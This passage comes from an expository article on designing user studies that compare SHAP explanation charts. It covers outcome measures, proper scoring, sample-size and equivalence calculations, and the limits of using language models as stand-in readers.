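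Four sentences that a language model might put beside the example house's waterfall plot show why checking the numbers isn't enough.

| Sentence | What is wrong | Would comparing it with the SHAP values reveal this? |
|---|---|---|
| "Distance adds 3 and rooms add 6." | The numbers are the wrong way round | Yes |
| "Distance adds 6, so a house farther out would cost more." | The number is right, but the price falls to 31 at 8 km | No |
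| "Distance adds 6 because buyers like quiet areas." | Nothing in the model concerns quiet or buyers' reasons | No |
| "Distance adds 6 compared with the average over the background houses." | Nothing | Nothing to find |

The second sentence contains the mistake that most people made in the house price quiz. Without the text, a reader might hesitate before making this mistake, but a confidently worded paragraph would lead them to accept it.

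For a standard chart, a template is safer than free text. Chromik's software used one, inserting the SHAP values into fixed wording. A template can't swap two numbers or invent a reason unless its author made the mistake, and an expert can check the wording once for all cases. For the house, it could print: "The predicted price is 36, which is 9 above the average of 27. Compared with the background houses, this house's distance accounts for 6 of the difference and its rooms for 3. These numbers do not show what would happen if the house were farther out." Readers may still ignore the last sentence, so it would be useful to add a control that recalculates the price at another distance.

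## What a study of explanation formats needs to measure

No experiment settles whether a bank should use a waterfall plot or a bar chart with a warning sentence. The closest ones combined several abilities in one score, compared charts that showed different numbers, or had too few readers to detect a small difference. A better study would start by measuring each reading ability separately.

### Eight outcomes

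The example house has a base value of 27, attributions of +6 for distance and +3 for rooms, and a prediction of 36. These numbers are enough to write a sample question for each outcome.

| Outcome | Sample question | Best answer |
|---|---|---|
| Reading values | How much does the chart credit to rooms? | 3 |
| Understanding the quantity | The chart credits +6 to distance. Compared with what? | The average over the background houses |
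| Declining to answer | Going by this chart alone, would the predicted price rise if the house were 8 km out? | You cannot tell |
| Predicting the model | What will the model predict for a new house, 8 km out with 5 rooms? | 31 |
| Detecting errors | A surveyor would credit only 1 to the rooms and agrees with the rest. Is the model's price too high or too low? | Too high |
| Deciding well | The seller wants 35. Do you buy? | Yes, if the house is worth more than 35 |
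| Confidence | How likely is it that your last answer was right, from 0% to 100%? | The true chance |
| Time | None, because the software records it | Meaningful only beside accuracy |

One chart doesn't settle the price of a house 8 km out, but someone who has studied a dozen houses may be able to estimate it. The questions about declining to answer and predicting a price both concern such a house, so they should go in separate parts of the study, where they won't seem to contradict each other. The house to be predicted should come without a chart, which would give the answer away.

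"You cannot tell" also needs careful scoring. If it were always the right answer, a reader could get full marks by choosing it every time. The study should therefore mix in similar questions that the chart does answer. The score should be the percentage of unanswerable questions on which the reader chose "You cannot tell", minus the percentage of answerable questions on which they chose it. A reader who always chooses it then gets 100% minus 100%, or zero.

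Confidence is easier to interpret as a probability than as a rating from 1 to 5. Guo and colleagues note that only "proper" scoring rules give people a reason to report what they really believe. One such rule charges the squared gap between the stated probability $p$ and the result, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the reader's true chance of being right is $q$, the expected charge is

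$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2$$

The average penalty is smallest when $p = q$, so readers can't lower it by exaggerating their confidence. A reader who is right half the time gets an average penalty of 0.41 by saying 90% and 0.25 by saying 50%.

If a study added its outcomes into one total, the ranking of formats would depend on the mix of questions. In the house price quiz by Collaris and colleagues, a total based only on sign questions would have hidden the force plot's weakness on basic ones. The same feature can also help a format on one outcome and hurt it on another. For example, a long red bar labelled "+6" is quick to read but may encourage readers to think that a house farther out would cost more.

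### Why ratings cannot replace scores

A study would be much easier to run if it just asked people which chart they prefer, or gave everyone one convenient task. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) tested both shortcuts in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*. Participants saw 24 photographs of meals, along with a simulated AI's judgment of whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients. The AI was right 75% of the time. One kind of explanation showed four similar meals, and the other listed the ingredients the AI had recognized.

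In the first experiment, the researchers told 183 people the meals' true fat content and asked them to predict the AI's answer. In the second, 102 people made their own judgments about the meals, and 65 of them had the AI's recommendation and an explanation.

| Task and measure | Similar meals | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the AI: correct | 64% | 64% |
| Predicting the AI: trust, out of 5 | 3.55 | 3.40 |
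| Predicting the AI: preferred by | 62% | 38% |
| Judging meals: correct when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Judging meals: correct when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |
| Judging meals: trust, out of 5 | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Judging meals: preferred by | 37% | 63% |

Changing the task reversed people's preferences. In the second experiment, most people also preferred the explanation that left them worse at catching the AI's mistakes. A researcher who had only the prediction scores would have reported a tie and missed a difference of 15 percentage points.

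Buçinca and colleagues think the reason is effort. People have to study the explanation to predict the AI, but when judging a meal they can just accept its recommendation. The researchers repeated both experiments and got the same main results. But neither explanation was a chart, and the two kinds contained different information, so the gap between charts of the same numbers could be much smaller.

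Eleven more people judged meals while thinking aloud. Eight of them preferred the similar meals, as most people had in the prediction task. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that having to talk made the participants study the explanations more closely. If so, people in think-aloud studies will tend to read more carefully than ordinary users do. The participants were also mostly graduate students, which could explain the result too.

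A well-made questionnaire doesn't remove the problem. Schuff, Adel and Vu built a scale to measure how predictable a system feels. They started with 60 statements, had six experts rate them, and asked 25 crowd workers to explain how they understood the wording. They then used a test with 200 people to cut the remaining twelve statements to six, such as "I observed enough system responses to predict how the system behaves" and "There is a consistent pattern in the system's behavior". People rate each statement from 1 to 7, and the score is the average.

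By the usual standards, the scale is excellent. The six answers had an average correlation $\bar r$ of 0.804 with each other, which gives a reliability (Cronbach's alpha) of

$$\alpha = \frac{6\bar r}{1 + 5\bar r} = \frac{4.82}{5.02} = 0.96$$

The scores also reflected real differences between the classifiers. Each of the 200 people saw one of five made-up classifiers of coloured shapes, which varied in how many examples they showed and how consistent they were. Which classifier a person saw accounted for about a quarter of the variation in scores.

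But alpha measures whether the six answers agree with each other, and all six can be wrong together. When another 200 people predicted the sentiment classifier's outputs, the correlation between the scale and correct predictions was 0.05, and the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere from −0.09 to 0.19. In a more flexible model that also accounted for trust and several other factors, higher scores went with moderately better predictions, so the feeling may carry a little information, but far too little to replace the test.

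Ratings are sometimes more closely related to performance. In the house price study, people who found a chart more informative also tended to answer more questions correctly. A researcher can't know in advance whether ratings will match performance, so they are worth collecting only alongside scores. Ratings may show whether people would choose to use a chart.

### Keeping everything else the same

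Every format should show the same base value, attributions and prediction, with the same rounding and, where the layout allows, the same feature order. Extra details can spoil the comparison even when the contributions match, as in *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*. The scale should also stay fixed across cases, because readers often miss a change in it.

Two control groups would show whether the charts help at all. One gets the prediction without an explanation, and the other gets a placebo explanation, with bars of random length. The placebo is useful only for testing how well people predict the model's output, catch its errors and make decisions. It can't test how well they read values, because a random bar is as easy to read as a real one.

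It also helps to use a model whose formula the researchers know, because they can then work out the right answer to every question and calculate the SHAP values exactly. Collaris and colleagues assumed that their attributions described the model accurately. That assumption matters a great deal for a question about the model's next prediction, but hardly at all for a question about which bar is longest.

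Researchers can also vary fidelity on purpose. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) showed participants graphs of a quantity over time, with a heatmap marking the part that supposedly determined a simulated AI's answer. Depending on the group, the marked part overlapped by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% with the part that actually determined the answer. Participants predicted the AI's answers in 20 practice trials with feedback, then in 20 test trials without it. Drawing the same explanations in two ways would show whether one drawing makes an inaccurate explanation easier to notice.

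A study needs to plan the practice it gives people as carefully as the charts. In *CoAX*, Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) gave 335 people two sessions, each with ten practice cases, 18 test cases with an explanation and 18 without. People who had practised with explanations generally predicted the model better than those who never saw any, even when tested without them. When signed attributions were on the screen, people's answers fitted a strategy of adding up the bars. Without the bars, only 32% to 65% of sessions still fitted that strategy, depending on the dataset. Testing people only with the chart in view would have measured how well they added up the bars, but not what they had learned.

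Another 165 people failed a comprehension check and didn't take part. Such checks are reasonable, but they should come before anyone is assigned a chart. If more people fail with a difficult chart, removing them leaves better readers in that chart's group and makes the chart look easier than it is.

A study also needs to account for the order of the charts, because the first can serve as practice for the second. Researchers can avoid this problem by showing each person only one format, or measure it by showing two in random order.

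Finally, the researchers should preregister the study by publishing the main outcome, the comparisons and the rules for excluding participants before they collect any data. With eight outcomes and several charts, someone who chooses the outcome and comparisons after seeing the data can nearly always find a result that favors one chart.

### How many readers

Suppose each person sees one chart, and the researchers want to detect a difference of $d$ standard deviations between two charts. The number of readers needed per chart is approximately

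$$n = \frac{2\,(z_{1-\alpha/2} + z_{1-\beta})^2}{d^2}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the accepted risk of finding a difference that isn't there, and $1-\beta$ is the power, the chance of detecting a real one. The $z$ values come from the normal distribution. Three charts make three pairs, so a total risk of 5% leaves about 1.7% for each pair, which gives $z = 2.39$. For 80% power, the other value is 0.84. With $d = 0.2$,

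$$n = \frac{2 \times (2.39 + 0.84)^2}{0.2^2} \approx 520$$

or about 1,570 people for three charts.

Collaris and colleagues planned for a difference of 0.5 with 90% power, which by their calculation took about 288 people, or 96 per chart. With 96 readers per chart and one chart each, a study would detect a difference of 0.2 only about 16% of the time. (Their participants each saw two charts, so their chances were somewhat better than that.)

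If scores have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, a difference of 0.2 amounts to 4 points.

A study needs far fewer participants if each person uses both charts. If the correlation between a person's two scores is 0.5, about 260 people who see both charts provide as much information as 1,050 who see one each. The drawback is that everyone has already seen one chart when they read the second. The study also needs enough cases, however many people take part. With only two houses, a chart might do well because of the particular lengths of their bars, and adding more readers wouldn't reveal this.

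A study needs an even larger sample to find out who benefits. Detecting whether practice changes one chart's lead over another by 0.2 takes about four times as many people as detecting a lead of 0.2.

### Showing that two charts are equally good

To show that two charts are about equally good, researchers choose a margin, the largest difference they would ignore. They then test whether the data rule out a difference larger than the margin in either direction. For a single comparison, this means checking whether the whole 90% confidence interval lies inside the margin.

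| Difference between charts | 90% interval | Conclusion with a margin of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | −0.07 to 0.13 | Equally good for practical purposes |
| 0.03 | −0.22 to 0.28 | Undecided |
| 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.20 | One is better, by too little to matter |
| 0.35 | 0.25 to 0.45 | One is clearly better |

The first two rows have the same measured difference and would both count as "no significant difference". Counting only the first chart each person saw, the house price study had about 89 readers per chart, which gives an interval of roughly 0.25 on either side of the measured difference. That interval is too wide to show that bars and waterfall plots were equivalent within 0.2, even if their averages had been identical.

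Proving a tie takes slightly more people than finding a difference of the same size. For three comparisons, a margin of 0.2 and two charts that really are equally good, the number is

$$n = \frac{2\,(z_{1-\alpha} + z_{1-\beta/2})^2}{0.2^2} = \frac{2 \times (2.13 + 1.28)^2}{0.04} \approx 580$$

per chart. If the true difference is 0.1, it rises to about 1,760, because the result now has to fall in a much narrower space. The margin should come from the consequences of a mistake, and the researchers have to fix it in advance. Anyone can prove equivalence by picking a generous one later.

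### Language models as stand-in readers

Because these numbers are expensive, researchers might want to use language models in place of people. Current models read charts well enough. In *LLMs have Visualization Literacy*, Seto, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash a standard 53-question test of chart reading, rewritten so that the models couldn't have memorized the answers. The models scored better than people had. They were poor at noticing misleading charts unless prompted to look for them, though newer models may have improved.

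An AI model used in place of human readers has to make the same mistakes as people, at about the same rate with each chart. A model that reads every bar perfectly is a poor stand-in because it would score the same on formats that people find very different. Models may also have been trained on the warnings in SHAP's documentation, which most people have not read.

How data is presented affects what a language model concludes. In *Does visualization help AI understand data?*, Li, Sun and Wattenberg (2025) gave GPT 4.1 and Claude 3.5 a set of numbers, sometimes with a scatter plot of them. The plot helped the models find clusters, curves and outliers, while a blank image didn't. A plot of the wrong data made their answers worse, and in the clustering task the models mentioned the mismatch in only 7 of 800 trials. These results don't show that the models respond to a waterfall plot as a loan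 officer would.

Other simulated readers never see a drawing. In *ConSim* (2025), language models received explanations as text, with importance sorted into four levels. The paper presents this as an inexpensive first approximation that doesn't replace human studies. Rawshan and colleagues wrote a small model of human memory and attention, which recalls similar past cases or adds up attributions. For attribution charts, it matched individual answers more closely than three standard machine learning models did. But two of those three did better on a measure that penalizes complexity, scoring 21.3 and 22.3 against its 25.7, where lower is better. The model takes the attributions themselves as input, so it would give the same answers for bars and a force plot unless someone added a description of how people misjudge each one. Rawshan and colleagues recommend using it to form hypotheses, which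 human studies then have to test.

Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, explain why it isn't enough for language models' answers to match people's well in general. In a comparison they cite, language models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects from 156 published experiments but, depending on the model, also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people. In a study comparing charts, where a tie is likely, simulated readers could therefore show a difference that real readers would not. Simulated answers also tend to vary too little and to exaggerate effects.

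Hullman and colleagues see more promise in combining many simulated readers with a smaller number of people. If $f$ is the simulated answer and $Y$ the human one, a simple version of the estimate is

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f(\tilde X_j) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(Y_i - f(X_i)\bigr)$$

The first term is the average over $N$ simulated readers, and the second corrects that average using the real answers of $n$ people whose answers the model also simulated. If the waterfall plot leads by 12 points among the simulated readers, but the simulation overstates its lead by 8 points for the $n$ people, the corrected lead is 4 points.

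Simulated readers can reduce the number of people a study needs, but the reduction depends on how well the model predicts individual answers. If simulated and real answers have a correlation of 0.5, the study still needs 75% as many people, even with ideal weighting and unlimited simulated readers. At a correlation of 0.3, it needs 91%. The weak agreement between models and people in Hong and Roth's study suggests that the reduction could be small. For now, simulated readers are most useful before the experiment, for finding ambiguous questions and mistakes in the answer key.

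### A design for four formats

The study would compare a bar chart, a waterfall plot, a force plot and a plain table, all of which would print the base value, every attribution and the prediction. Including the table would show whether drawing the numbers helps at all. Half the readers of each format would also get the same written caution that the numbers don't show what would happen if a feature changed.

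The model is a known formula with six features. It has a curve for distance, as in the example house, and a planted fault. The model adds 8 for a house with both a garden and a garage, although readers have a fact sheet showing that experts value the pair at 2. The background houses have neither, so SHAP credits 4 to each. Readers can catch the fault only by adding the two attributions, which gives the explanation a fair chance to be useful. Half the participants see an invented product with meaningless feature names instead of houses, so they can't answer from common sense.

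Each of the four formats has 600 readers, which gives at least 80% power both to detect a difference of 0.2 from the bar chart and to show equivalence within 0.2. Another 300 people see only the prediction, and 300 see random attributions, spread across the four formats. Rawshan and colleagues paid £9 per person for about 35 minutes. At that rate, paying the 3,000 participants would cost £27,000 before fees.

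Everyone passes a short arithmetic and chart-reading check before the software assigns a group. The session then has five parts.

1. A short tutorial and ten practice cases, after which participants learn whether their answers were right.
2. Twelve decisions about whether to buy at a stated price, with the prediction and the chart in view. The planted fault affects four of them. Participants also state how likely each decision is to be right.
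3. The six-item predictability scale.
4. Twelve predictions of the model's output for new cases, without charts.
5. A quiz with charts on reading values, understanding the quantity and declining to answer.

People make their decisions before the quiz because the quiz would make them study the charts more closely. Each person gets a random selection from a hundred cases. The main outcome is the combined score for understanding and declining, the abilities earlier readers most clearly lacked. The researchers compare the bar format with each of the others on this score and report the remaining outcomes separately, with intervals.

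| Result | What it would favour |
|---|---|
| Waterfall plot ahead on the main outcome or on catching the fault, and equivalent to bars elsewhere | The waterfall plot |
| Bars ahead on the main outcome, and no worse on decisions | Bars |
| Force plot equivalent to bars on every outcome | Either one, depending on the space available |
| Table equivalent to bars or better on every outcome | The table, since drawing the numbers adds nothing |
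| Four formats equivalent, but the sentence improves declining | Any of the formats, with the sentence |
| No format better than random attributions on decisions | None of them for this kind of decision |
| Intervals that include both zero and differences above 0.2 | No choice yet |

If readers did best on decisions with the waterfall plot but best on declining to answer with bars, the bank would have to choose based on how the charts will be used. The waterfall plot would suit a loan officer who checks predictions, while bars would be safer for an applicant who wants to know what to change.

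The test of the sentence is the most precise, because 1,200 people see it and 1,200 don't, which is enough to detect a difference of about 0.11. Professional users would be much harder to recruit. With a separate group of 50 professionals per format, the study could detect only differences of about 0.65 or more. That would be enough to identify a chart that fails badly with professionals, but not to choose between two good ones.
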